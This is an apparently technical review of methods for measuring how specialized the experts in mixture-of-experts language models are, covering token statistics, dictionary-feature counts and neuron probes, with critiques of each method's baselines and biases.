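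The model's prediction combines contributions from every layer, so an expert's own output has to be measured separately. Herbst and colleagues multiply an expert's output vector by the model's output matrix, a technique called the logit lens, and record the tokens that the vector promotes most. They score these tokens with the same cluster-based divergence measure they use for the tokens the expert receives, so the input and output scores are comparable.

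In OLMoE, the output score rises sharply in the late layers. The layer-15 expert that closes LaTeX brackets scores 0.07 for input and 0.35 for output with 5,000 clusters. A layer-14 expert scores 0.10 for input and 0.42 for output. It receives mostly common connecting words in texts about role-playing games, and promotes terms such as "raid" and "spell". A layer-9 expert scores slightly higher for input (0.18) than for output (0.13). It receives fragments of names, many of them Asian or African, and promotes a wide variety of other fragments.

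Herbst and colleagues also argue that late experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad domains, citing output scores that are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. This is weaker evidence than the gap between input and output scores, because merging clusters can only hide differences between two distributions, so finer clusters tend to raise any expert's divergence. For the LaTeX expert, the output score rises about sevenfold between 10 and 5,000 clusters, but the input score, which Herbst and colleagues treat as showing almost no specialization, also rises more than fivefold.

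### The same counts from the expert's side

Suppose "Jesus" occurs 100 times in a text and one expert receives 90 of those occurrences. Its vocabulary specialization for "Jesus" is 90%. But if the expert receives 10,000 tokens in total, "Jesus" makes up only 0.9% of its input, and the other 9,910 tokens could be unrelated to religion. The 90% alone therefore doesn't show that it is a religion expert.

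Vocabulary entropy, $H(T \mid e)$, instead measures how widely all the tokens an expert receives are spread across token IDs. If the other 9,910 tokens in the example consist of 991 different token IDs with ten occurrences each, the vocabulary entropy is 9.94 bits. The maximum for 992 token IDs is 9.95 bits, so the expert's vocabulary is almost as spread out as it could be. Conversely, an expert that receives only commas, but just one in twenty of the commas in the text, has a vocabulary entropy of zero and a vocabulary specialization of 5%.

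The choice of direction also changes the published lists of typical tokens. *Self-Routing* (2026), which describes a parameter-free router, lists the 20 token IDs that each expert receives most often, from about 4.5 million positions of web text. From the middle layers onward, the lists show stable patterns of punctuation, function words, numbers and word fragments. Ranking by count favors common tokens such as commas, while ranking by the share of a word's occurrences that go to the expert, as in the OLMoE table, can put rare and distinctive words first. If one model's list contains commas and articles and another's contains religious terms, the ranking method may explain the contrast more than any difference between the experts.

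Token lists can still explain a good deal. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that "can", "will" and "would" share one expert, and "have", "has" and "had" another. An expert used often for both code and mathematics received the equals sign, the line break and the word "and" especially often. But a token list doesn't show how routing depends on context, which may be why Lasy and colleagues predicted routing in gpt-oss-20b less well from descriptions based on token counts (a score of 0.30) than from those based on dictionary features (0.49).

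### Scores for a whole layer

To compare routers, researchers need one number per layer instead of one per word or expert. One option is the mutual information between the token ID $T$ and the selected expert $E$, divided by the average of their entropies:

$$\text{NMI}(T, E) = \frac{2\, I(T;E)}{H(T) + H(E)}$$

This normalized mutual information is 0 when the token ID and the expert are independent, and 1 when each determines the other. *Multi-level context Modeling for consistent expert selection in Mixture-of-Experts* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with clusters of similar meaning in place of token IDs.

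Another option is to measure how much the experts' vocabularies differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two experts' token distributions is zero if both receive the same words in the same proportions and one bit if they share no words. Averaging it over all pairs of experts gives a score for the layer.

A small example shows which kind of routing gets a high score. A text consists of four equally common words, "bank", "branch", "bond" and "stock". Each has its financial meaning half the time and another meaning otherwise (a riverside, part of a tree, a chemical link, a soup base). The layer sends each token to one of two experts. A router that sorts by word sends every "bank" and "branch" to one expert and every "bond" and "stock" to the other. A router that sorts by meaning sends all the financial uses to one expert and all the other uses to the other.

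| Router | Highest vocabulary specialization | Vocabulary entropy of each expert | Normalized mutual information | Divergence between the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by word | 100% | 1 bit | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Sorts by meaning | 50% | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

By every measure in the table, the router that sorts by meaning looks like one that assigns tokens at random. Real text is less extreme because most words are used mainly in one sense and related words often occur together, so a router that follows meaning would usually get positive scores. But if each expert's share of tokens is held fixed, the mutual information between expert and token ID is highest when the token ID alone determines the expert, and any sensitivity to context lowers it.

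### Two routers trained alike

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, applied all three kinds of layer-wide score to a controlled comparison. Their Semantic Resonance Architecture gives each expert a learned vector $a_e$, called a semantic anchor, and scores a token by the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and the anchor:

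$$s_e = \tau\, \frac{h \cdot a_e}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert a_e \rVert}$$

The learned constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the router distinguishes between experts. Anyone can check how close a token lies to an anchor, which Ternovtsii and Bilak consider the main advantage over an ordinary linear router. The difference is modest, since a linear router also scores each expert by the dot product of the hidden state with one learned vector. Cosine routing removes the effect of the vectors' lengths.

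Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens, using a vocabulary of 32,000 token IDs. Each model has four layers of 256 experts and about 295 million parameters. Training began with one expert per token and switched to four at the third epoch. A load-balancing penalty applied whenever an expert's average router weight left a set range. The cosine and linear models had identical configurations apart from the router, and each was trained with three random seeds. The linear models predicted held-out text slightly better, with a perplexity of 12.45 against 12.57 (lower is better).

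The token statistics come from the validation text, with four experts per token. The table gives averages over the four layers and, where the paper reports it, the spread across seeds.

| Measure | Cosine router | Linear router |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized vocabulary entropy | 0.330 | 0.366 |
| Normalized mutual information, token and expert | 0.515 ± 0.006 | 0.512 ± 0.006 |
| Mean divergence between experts' vocabularies | 0.808 ± 0.001 | 0.805 ± 0.004 |

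Only vocabulary entropy shows a clear gap. If it is measured as a fraction of the full vocabulary's maximum entropy, about 15 bits, then 0.330 corresponds to an expert that receives about 31 equally common tokens, and 0.366 to one that receives about 45. The training schedule made a larger difference than the router. When training began with two experts per token instead of one, entropy rose to 0.384 for the cosine router and 0.416 for the linear one. This fits Ternovtsii and Bilak's conclusion that specialization depends mainly on the training recipe.

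Entropy can be low even when an expert's words are unrelated, because it depends only on how many words the expert receives and in what proportions. Ternovtsii and Bilak traced a sentence about a film's release through the first layer of one of their cosine models. "December" went mainly to an expert whose top tokens were other months. "Film" went to one whose top tokens were "film", "Qu" and "movie", and "positive" went to one whose top tokens were "is", "Bell" and "Mah". Replacing "Bell" and "Mah" with two other forms of "be" at the same frequencies would leave that expert's entropy unchanged.

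Ternovtsii and Bilak call the mutual-information score a "global monosemanticity measure". The name is misleading because a token-only router would get the highest score. They also add a caution, since language-model judges classed 44–54% of the experts as specialized in syntax. A score of 0.515 doesn't mean that experts are about half monosemantic, either. Suppose token IDs have an entropy of 10 bits, the 256 experts are used equally often, and each of a token's four selections counts separately. Even a perfect token-only router would then leave 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the four experts a given selection refers to. The maximum normalized score would be 0.67, and 0.515 is more than three quarters of that.

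The divergence of about 0.8 also needs careful interpretation. With 256 experts that each receive a few dozen common tokens out of 32,000, most pairs of experts would overlap little even if the tokens were assigned arbitrarily.

### Rare words and idle experts

All of these statistics are less reliable when counts are small. When $k = 1$, a word that occurs once always has a vocabulary specialization of 100% for some expert. If a word occurs twice and routing is uniformly random across 64 experts, both occurrences go to the same expert one time in 64. In a vocabulary with thousands of rare words, many would therefore get perfect scores even under random routing.

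Muennighoff and colleagues set a minimum of ten occurrences for their examples, which practically rules out perfect scores from purely random routing but doesn't prevent exaggerated ones. If a word truly goes to an expert 80% of the time, about 11% of samples of ten occurrences will show 100% ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$). A table of only the highest scores will tend to include such words.

Occurrences of a rare word also tend to come from the same few documents, so they are not independent. The full list for OLMoE's religious expert may contain an example. It includes the fragment "inde" among the words the expert receives and "rella" among the predicted tokens, both at 100%. Neither has an obvious connection with religion, but they look like the middle and end of "Cinderella". One retelling of the fairy tale could easily supply ten occurrences of each, all in much the same context.

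The result also depends on how a threshold is applied. In a comparison across domains with $k = 8$, Muennighoff and colleagues report that about 40% of the token IDs that reached expert 0 at least eight times in GitHub text went to it nearly every time. This threshold counts arrivals at the expert rather than occurrences in the text, so it removes many words that usually go elsewhere and raises the percentage. A stricter threshold of either kind gives steadier figures but discards rare names and technical terms, the words an expert might be most selective for.

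Vocabulary entropy is also misleading for experts that receive few tokens. An expert that receives 20 tokens, all different, has an entropy of $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits. Dividing this by the maximum of about 15 bits for a 32,000-token vocabulary gives 0.29, which is lower than the average for Ternovtsii and Bilak's cosine router, even though the 20 tokens give no evidence that the expert specializes in any word. Two such experts will also rarely share a word, so they raise the average divergence between vocabularies.

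A random baseline, like the one Herbst and colleagues use for their divergence score, can correct for this. For mutual information, Huang and colleagues shuffle the expert assignments within each layer, which preserves how often each expert is used but breaks any link between experts and tokens. They then subtract the shuffled score from the original. After this correction, their own router scored 0.143 and an earlier recurrent router only 0.0006, so almost all of the recurrent router's raw score came from sample size and uneven expert use.

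Mutual information with token IDs needs the correction even more than the version with clusters, because 32,000 token IDs and 256 experts make about 8.2 million possible pairs, most of which occur rarely or never. Ternovtsii and Bilak report uncorrected values, but the inflation is probably similar for both of their routers, so the comparison between the routers is more trustworthy than the value of 0.51.

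Idle experts might also explain why the cosine router has clearly lower vocabulary entropy but almost the same mutual information. The two are closely related:

$$I(T;E) = H(T) - \sum_e P(e)\, H(T \mid e)$$

The sum weights each expert's vocabulary entropy by the share of tokens it receives. If the gap between 0.330 and 0.366 held for that weighted average, it would amount to about half a bit, and the normalized mutual information would differ by roughly 0.06 under the assumptions used above, but the reported difference is 0.003. If the published entropies count every expert equally, a group of little-used experts could produce most of the gap while handling only a small fraction of the text. Variation between seeds is another possible explanation, since the paper gives no spread for the entropies. Weighting each expert's entropy by its share of tokens would show whether the cosine router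 narrows the vocabularies of the experts that receive most of the tokens.

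## Counting dictionary features per expert

Word counts can't show whether the "bank" that reaches an expert is a lender or a riverside, and the specificity of a label like "finance" depends on the person who chose it. Features from a sparse autoencoder avoid both problems in principle. The autoencoder learns its features from the model's own activations, one dictionary holds tens of thousands or more, and two uses of one word can activate different features. In RouterInterp, Lasy and colleagues therefore describe an expert by the features that lead the router to select it, and then ask how many different subjects those features cover.

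They worked with dictionaries of 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b. To find the features that matter for expert $e$, they start from its routing margin,

$$m_e = s_e - \tau_e,$$

where $s_e$ is the expert's score and $\tau_e$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects $e$ when the margin is positive. Removing a feature $f$ from the hidden state lowers the margin by roughly

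$$c_{e,f} = z_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla m_e,$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's strength on the token, $d_f$ is its direction, and $\nabla m_e$ describes how the margin responds to small changes in the hidden state. In gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts, suppose an expert scores 2.0 and the fourth-highest of the others scores 1.6. The margin is 0.4. If one feature contributes 0.5, removing it brings the margin to −0.1 and the expert loses its place.

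A feature ranks high for an expert when its positive contributions are larger, on average, on tokens routed to that expert than on other tokens. Each feature can belong to at most one expert. The count uses each expert's 20 highest-ranking features.

### Related subjects or unrelated ones

Lasy and colleagues designed the count to decide between two accounts of what an expert does. They call a fine-grained category of text, such as anatomy or diseases, a micro-domain. Micro-domains far outnumber experts, so several must share an expert. Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles similar micro-domains, so anatomy, diseases and medical procedures go to the same expert, which one could fairly call the medical expert. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles unrelated micro-domains, like one they describe that responds both to preprocessor directives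 in C and to spices and herbs.

They give two reasons to expect unrelated micro-domains to share an expert. One comes from superposition in neurons, where features that rarely occur together can use the same dimensions with little interference. An expert that handles C and spices will seldom need both skills on the same token, so it can apply a separate transformation to each. This argument seems to require more than one active expert per token. If a layer ran only one, features that occur together on a token would have to share that expert or go unprocessed, which would favor grouping related features. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and gpt-oss-20b runs four, so related features can go to different experts. The argument also omits a benefit of grouping related subjects, which is that they may need similar processing and could then share an expert's neurons.

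The other reason is load balancing, which spreads each domain's tokens over many experts when a batch contains only a few domains. OLMoE's batches hold about 4 million tokens, enough to cover many domains, so the argument applies there only if the trainers computed the load-balancing loss over much smaller slices. Load balancing also doesn't have to produce experts that mix unrelated subjects. Commas, verbs and numbers occur in every domain, so experts that divided text by grammar could balance the load within almost any batch while each handled one kind of token.

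### Eleven clusters out of fifty

To count subjects, Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each feature based on the text that activates it most. A small embedding model turned each description into a vector, and k-means clustering sorted the vectors into about 50 groups. An expert's score is the number of groups that contain at least one of its 20 features. They argue that the score should be 1 under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis and approach 20 under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis. They scored the deepest layer they had tested in each model. The mean score was 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

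Even unrelated features will sometimes fall into the same group, so 20 is too high a target. Suppose each description lands in one of 50 equally large groups at random. A given group misses one description with probability 0.98 and all 20 with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.668$. The expected number of occupied groups is then

$$50\,(1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6.$$

The experts score about two thirds of this. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert's features are somewhat more related than a random collection but still cover many separate subjects.

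The conclusion that an expert's features are more related than chance depends on the groups being equally large, which k-means doesn't guarantee. If five groups each held 14% of the descriptions and the other 45 shared the remaining 30%, randomly assigned features would fall into only 10.4 groups on average, fewer than the experts' features do. A better baseline would shuffle the selected features among the experts and count the groups again, because this keeps the real group sizes. It might well show less coherence than the published comparison suggests.

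A score of 1 is too strict a test for a coherent domain, because the 50 groups have to cover everything the features describe, from punctuation to chemistry. An expert for medicine could have features for organs, drug names, dosages and the layout of clinical reports, and these might easily occupy four or more groups. The score also depends on the number of groups. With 5 groups, 20 random descriptions would occupy 4.9 on average, and with 500 they would occupy 19.6. The comparison lacks a score for something that everyone agrees is one domain. One could take the 20 features that best identify medical papers, say, and count their groups in the same way. If they occupied eight, a mean of eleven would be much weaker evidence against domain experts.

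The count also does not record how an expert's features are distributed over the groups. An expert with ten features about medicine and ten others that each fall in a different group covers 11 groups. An expert whose 20 features form nine pairs and two singles also covers 11, although it has no main subject.

The fixed number of features causes a related problem. An expert that the router selects exactly when one feature, for financial institutions, is active is as monosemantic as an expert can be, but the method still assigns it 19 more features. If these make tiny, accidental contributions, they will scatter over the groups and give the expert a score close to the random one. Weighting each feature by its contribution to the margin would avoid this. The rule that a feature belongs to at most one expert probably also raises the scores. Several experts may respond to medical features, but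 the method assigns each feature to only one of them and fills the others' lists with other features.

More basically, an expert with a high count might still have a single job. Herbst and colleagues' expert for closing LaTeX brackets is in layer 15 of OLMoE, the layer that Lasy and colleagues scored. The features that lead the router to this expert could fall into many groups even though its output serves one purpose. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routing brings together tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing. Their count compares descriptions of the text in which features are active, so it can only detect similar content.

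I think the count is good evidence that experts don't each specialize in one narrow topic, at least in late layers, but much weaker evidence that an expert's functions are unrelated.

### How many features a routing decision needs

Lasy and colleagues support the count with a second experiment on gpt-oss-20b. For each expert, they trained a linear classifier to predict whether the router selects that expert for a token, using the dictionary features active on that token. The autoencoder allows about 128 active features per token. They then kept only some of these features, set the rest to zero, and measured the classifiers' F1 score, averaged over the experts. F1 combines precision (what share of predicted selections are right) and recall (what share of actual selections the classifier finds).

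| Features kept per token | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.185 | 0.089 | 0.280 |
| 8 | 0.235 | 0.380 | 0.267 | 0.249 | 0.617 |
| 32 | 0.490 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.414 | 0.749 |
| 64 | 0.576 | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.400 | 0.777 |
| 128 | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

Prediction generally improves as more features remain, with small dips in layers 4 and 16. Lasy and colleagues take this as a sign that routing depends on multiple distinct concepts, as it would if experts were polysemantic.

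But monosemantic experts would produce the same trend. Suppose each of the 32 experts followed exactly one feature, and every token contained four of those 32 features, one for each expert that the router selects. With only one feature kept, the classifiers could identify at most one of the four selections, so recall would be at most 0.25 and F1 at most 0.4, even with perfect precision. F1 could reach 1 once all four features were kept. It would rise more slowly if the token also contained dozens of features irrelevant to routing.

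The experiment also measures something different from what the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis describes. Any one item from a list of alternatives may be enough to select an expert for C directives or spices, so such an expert needs many features across a whole corpus but perhaps only one on any given token. Layer 20 looks a little like this, since eight features per token give 78% of the full score even though the average expert's top features occupy 11 groups. In layer 12, eight features give only 37%, so the router seems to add up many small pieces of evidence for each decision.

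In another test, Lasy and colleagues gave the classifiers a fixed set of features for each expert and enlarged the set step by step. Beyond about 50 features, the score improved only gradually. They infer that many features carry overlapping information about routing, so the number of features may be far higher than the number of distinct concepts.

### What a larger dictionary does to the count

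A different autoencoder would find different features in the same model. In layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the autoencoder fails to reproduce 19% of the variance in the hidden state. In that layer, classifiers predicted routing better from 128 of the hidden state's raw coordinates than from 128 dictionary features (0.559 against 0.439). The cluster count for OLMoE comes from the layer with the worst reconstruction of the four measured in that model, where 22% of the variance is missing.

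Size matters even when reconstruction is good, as a count on the output side of an expert illustrates. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained dictionaries of $2^{20}$ features, about a million, on the summed output of a layer's experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Before its cutoff, the autoencoder computes a feature's strength as a constant plus a weighted sum over the layer's output, and that output is itself a sum over the selected experts. The strength of feature $i$ therefore divides exactly among them:

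$$z_i = b_i + \sum_{e \in \text{top-}k} p_e \, w_i \cdot E_e(h)$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of weights that the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. Zhuo and colleagues drop the negative terms, scale the rest into shares that sum to one, and average each expert's share over the tokens on which the feature is active. An expert dominates a feature if its average share is at least 0.2. In the three layers they examined, 57–62% of features had exactly one dominating expert, and 4–14% had none.

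The threshold is easier to meet than it looks. Zhuo and colleagues compare it with 1/128 (about 0.008), the share each expert would have if all 128 contributed equally. But a narrow feature is active on similar tokens, and the router may send nearly all of them to the same eight experts. If those eight contributed equally, each would have an average share of 0.125. Chance can also raise the largest share for features that are rarely active. If eight experts' contributions were independent draws from one exponential distribution, the largest would average 34% of the total. In layer 30, the largest observed share for a single token averaged 51%, so the concentration is probably real, but smaller than a comparison with equal shares would imply.

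On average, an expert dominated between 9,170 and 11,439 features, depending on the layer. These averages depend on the size of the dictionary, so they don't show that each expert handles ten thousand concepts. Dividing about a million features among 128 experts gives 8,192 each, and multiplying that by the average number of dominating experts per feature, between 1.1 and 1.4, gives the published figures. A dictionary twice as large would roughly double them without any change to the model. Differences between experts in the same layer are more informative. In layer 30, the mean was 9,170, but one expert dominated only 224 features.

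Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionaries are also subject to feature splitting and absorption. Splitting would affect RouterInterp's count because the number of features per expert is fixed at 20. Suppose an expert handles medicine, sailing and tax law. A small dictionary might have one feature for each, and the expert's other 17 features would be less relevant ones from all over the dictionary. A large dictionary might have 20 features for medicine alone, all more predictive than any feature for sailing. The expert's features would then fall into a few groups at most, and it would look like a medical specialist. So the similar counts for OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b don't show that their experts are similarly mixed, since one dictionary is four times the size of the other.

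If absorption occurs, a description in an expert's list may refer to a word where one would expect a concept. For example, the list may contain "bruise" instead of injuries because a separate "bruise" feature activates on that word and the injuries feature does not.

Zhuo and colleagues also found experts with a clear theme. A language model classified 86.7% of a sample of one expert's features as concerning Java development, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from the other experts. The shares for experts on front-end web code, geometry and polynomial arithmetic were 79%, 78% and 59%. These findings are hard to compare with RouterInterp's result, which seems to be the opposite, because the methods differ in nearly every respect. Qwen3 has more experts per layer than either of the other models, the features describe an expert's output instead of what selects it, and Zhuo and colleagues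 chose these four experts as examples after looking at their most frequent words. Another expert in the same layer had two themes, algorithms and physical fitness, as expected under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis. Feature splitting also affects the percentages. If the dictionary has hundreds of features for individual Java libraries and only a few for everything else the expert does, most of the expert's features can concern Java even when most of the text it processes does not.

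### Known features and separate dictionaries

In a toy model nobody has to learn a dictionary, because the researchers choose the features themselves. Chaudhari and colleagues trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features and reconstruct them, with ten experts of ten dimensions each and one expert per input. For each feature they computed the fraction of a dimension it has to itself inside an expert:

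$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i^e \cdot W_j^e)^2}$$

$W_i^e$ is the direction that expert $e$ uses for feature $i$, and $\hat{W}_i^e$ is that direction scaled to length one. A feature orthogonal to all the others scores 1, and two equally strong features that point in opposite directions score 0.5 each. A feature the expert hasn't learned scores 0.

They then counted the features that each expert represents without superposition. Of 1,000 experts from 100 randomly initialized models, 461 had no such feature, 387 had one, and 152 had two or more. When they instead initialized the router so that each expert began with its own set of features, only 335 had none and 283 had two or more. Routing matched the features that experts represented fairly well. With random initialization, an expert that represented one feature without superposition received 67% of the inputs in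 which only that feature was present, but about 10% of all inputs.

The count has the opposite meaning from RouterInterp's. For Chaudhari and colleagues, more clean features make an expert more specialized. By Lasy and colleagues' standard, an expert with four clean but unrelated features is polysemantic. Both descriptions can be correct, because the first concerns interference inside the expert and the second concerns the variety of inputs that reach it. The toy model can't show whether an expert's features are related in meaning, because its features are independent random numbers. It also runs only one expert per input, so it can't send related features of the same input to different experts.

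Another approach gives every expert in a real model its own dictionary. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, did this for one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the router selects 8 of 128 experts for each token. Each expert's dictionary has 512 features, and the method uses up to four of them to reconstruct a selected expert's output. Each token therefore has 4,096 candidate features out of 65,536, and at most 32 are active.

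After ten million tokens of training, the dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' weighted outputs. Bistras and Johnson compared them with three alternatives. Dictionaries assigned by an expert's rank in the router's ordering explained 48.1% with the same total number of features, and 45.8% in a smaller version with 512 features per rank. When they reassigned the dictionaries to experts at random for each sequence, the figure fell to 38.7%. Knowing which expert produced an output therefore helps to reconstruct it.

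Some of that help has nothing to do with concepts. Each expert in this model can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions of the hidden state, so knowing which expert produced an output narrows down where that output can lie. Bistras and Johnson didn't measure how much of the advantage this accounts for. They also didn't test whether people can interpret the features, or whether different dictionaries learned the same ones. Counting features now would be pointless, because every expert has 512 by design. But if someone labelled the features and merged the duplicates, one could compare experts without first deciding which one a shared feature belongs to.

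### Specialization during training

Falke and colleagues note that there is no established metric for how specialized experts are. *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* proposes one, the Semantic Specialization Index, which uses autoencoder features to measure how far experts specialize by meaning. The index changes non-monotonically during training and doesn't keep increasing as the model gets better at predicting text. The paper suggests that there may be an optimal level of specialization.

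That is a reasonable hypothesis, but changes in the index alone can't establish it, because a model might improve for other reasons while its experts become less specialized. To show that a certain level of specialization is best, researchers would have to vary specialization on its own and measure the effect on prediction. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, are also hard to compare with any index built on dictionary features. A dictionary learned from one checkpoint may fit another badly, and dictionaries learned separately may split features differently, so part of a rise or fall in the index could come from the autoencoders.

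*Output Dilution* (2026) reports much less change during training for a single subject, moral content. It follows OLMoE through 11 checkpoints, using a classifier for each expert to detect that content. At the earliest checkpoint, after about 0.4% of training, the classifiers in the best layer already averaged 92.1% accuracy, and 1,006 of the model's 1,024 experts had classifiers above 75%. No group of experts specializing in moral content appeared later. The Gini coefficient of the experts' accuracies, which measures concentration and is 0 when all are equal, never exceeded 0.03.

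The coefficient is weaker evidence than the high average, because accuracies can't differ much. If one expert in a layer of 64 had a classifier with 100% accuracy and the other 63 had classifiers at 50%, which is chance, the coefficient would be only 0.015. The average rules out that case and shows that information about moral content is available in nearly every expert. This doesn't show that experts fail to specialize in other subjects, or even that the router ignores moral content, since an expert can carry information that played no part in its selection. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Semantic Specialization Index, which is meant to cover meaning in general.

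### Features that stand for words

All of these counts would be more useful if dictionary features stood for meanings, but many seem to stand for words. Lasy and colleagues list five features of a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. One responds to "bruis" and its variants, along with fragments such as "blister" and "abras". Another responds to "diode", "resistor" and "rectifier", and a third to the ends of brand and company names. The other two respond to punctuation and symbols in code and other structured text, and their descriptions are so similar that it is hard to say whether they should count as one subject or two.

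A token-only router could send a list of unrelated words to one expert. The expert's features would fall into several groups, so it would look polysemantic, as if it served unrelated concepts, when it only had a list of unrelated words. A token-only router could also produce an expert for "Armenian", "Iraq" and "Lebanon", like the one in layer 7 of OLMoE. That expert's features would probably fall into one or two groups, so it would look like an expert on geography. The count therefore depends on whether an expert's words are related in meaning, regardless of whether the router uses context.

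The count for an expert that receives every "bank" depends on the dictionary. If the dictionary has a single feature for the word, "bank" adds one group to the count. If it has separate features for lenders and riversides, the expert occupies at least two groups, and the count correctly separates it from an expert that receives "bank" only when it means a lender.

Some features make such distinctions. Zhuo and colleagues describe one that is active on the "<=" sign only when it is in the loop condition of a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. It is less clear how common such features are. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares matched pairs of texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, neither of which has experts. The most specialized features in both models followed syntax much more than meaning,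 while the overall pattern of active features grouped texts by meaning. If this also holds in mixture-of-experts models, describing an expert by its most predictive features one at a time will tend to overstate how much it sorts by word. Researchers could at least check whether each of those features is active on every occurrence of its words or only on some, and report the two kinds separately.

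## Neuron probes, automatic labels and coherence judges

Researchers don't need a learned dictionary if they choose the concepts first and then look for them among an expert's neurons. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a concept is present. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the classifier to $k$ neurons, a technique called k-sparse probing. If one neuron predicts the concept as well as 64 do, that neuron is largely dedicated to that concept, whereas a concept that takes dozens of neurons to predict is spread across many of them.

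Herbst and colleagues used this technique to compare six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, in which every token passes through the same feed-forward network. They tested 58 concepts and collected 5,000 tokens for each, half of them examples of the concept. For every neuron $j$ they computed how much its average activation differs between examples ($y=1$) and other tokens ($y=0$):

$$\delta_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[a_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[a_j \mid y=0]\,\big|$$

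Herbst and colleagues kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, trained a logistic regression probe on three quarters of the tokens, and measured its F1 score on the rest. They repeated this for seven values of $k$ from 1 to 64. In the mixture-of-experts models, they trained a probe for every expert in every layer, using only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. For each concept and each $k$, they kept only the best of these probes. For dense models, they kept the probe from the best layer.

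Probes using a single neuron from the best experts often came close to a perfect F1 score, and adding neurons helped little. Dense models did much worse with one neuron and needed more to recover. The gap appeared in every concept category. OLMoE outperformed OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. Among the mixture-of-experts models, scores were higher where the router selects a smaller share of the experts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons toward monosemanticity, but don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

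### What a single-neuron probe can show

The list of concepts contains 16 parts of speech, 12 roles in LaTeX such as superscripts and numerators, 20 elements of computer code such as loops and null values, and 10 properties of text such as "leading capital" and "contains a digit". The 10 text properties depend only on a token's characters, so the token ID determines them. Parts of speech and LaTeX roles can depend on context, since "bank" may be a noun or a verb and $x$ may be in a numerator or a denominator. But none of the 58 concepts requires a neuron to distinguish two meanings of one noun, or to respond to one meaning in different words. The experiment can therefore support a claim about neurons for words, grammar and formatting, but it didn't test for neurons that represent a concept such as financial institutions.

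A high score also shows only that a neuron detects the concept well, and the same neuron may respond to other concepts. Suppose a neuron responds to Korean text as well as to null values in code. If the comparison tokens for "null value" all come from code, the neuron can still get a perfect score. This could easily happen, because Herbst and colleagues took their code concepts from GitHub and their LaTeX concepts from arXiv.

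Limiting each probe to tokens that reach the expert creates another problem. The 5,000 tokens start out balanced, but an expert that prefers determiners might receive nine determiners for every other token. If a share $p$ of the tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers yes has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 0.95, with no information from any neuron. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the classes for each expert. Without that step, choosing the best expert will favor those whose input the router has already sorted. They acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. A dense network has no such filter, so part of the gap at $k=1$ may come from routing rather than the neurons.

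Choosing the best expert also favors models with more experts. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, whereas Mixtral has 256 experts, OLMoE 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144. Mixtral also selects the largest share of its experts and Qwen3 the smallest, so the apparent benefit of sparse routing could partly reflect the number of candidates. Small test samples increase this bias. An average Qwen3 expert receives one sixteenth of the tokens, which leaves about 78 for testing. If every probe had a true accuracy of 80% and errors were independent, the best of 36 layers in a dense model, tested on 1,250 tokens each, would score about 82%, and the best of 6,144 experts, tested on 78 tokens each, about 95%. Herbst and colleagues divided the tokens only into training and test portions, so they presumably also used the test scores to choose the best expert. Real probes differ in quality and make related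 errors, so the actual bias could be smaller. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the bias.

The conclusion could still be true despite these problems. Superposition in an expert may well be lower, as it was in the toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues. But the evidence for monosemantic neurons in large models is weaker than the near-perfect scores suggest, and it is weakest for the claim that neurons respond to meanings.

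Herbst and colleagues extend their argument from neurons to whole experts. They argue that if an expert's neurons mostly represent one concept each, and the router sends the expert only related tokens, then its total output should amount to one higher-level task. They call this modular monosemanticity. The argument depends mostly on the second condition, because an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons and each could represent a different concept. Studies of routing disagree on whether the router does send an expert related tokens.

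### Labels written by a language model

To test whether whole experts are coherent, Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe every expert in 14 layers of three models: OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model on two million tokens of the Pile, cut into 32-token passages. For each expert, they ranked the passages by its largest contribution at any one token, measured by the norm of its weighted output, and kept the top 40. They gave an "explainer" model 20 of these, with the expert's tokens highlighted and the three words the expert most promoted where its contribution peaked. The explainer then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words.

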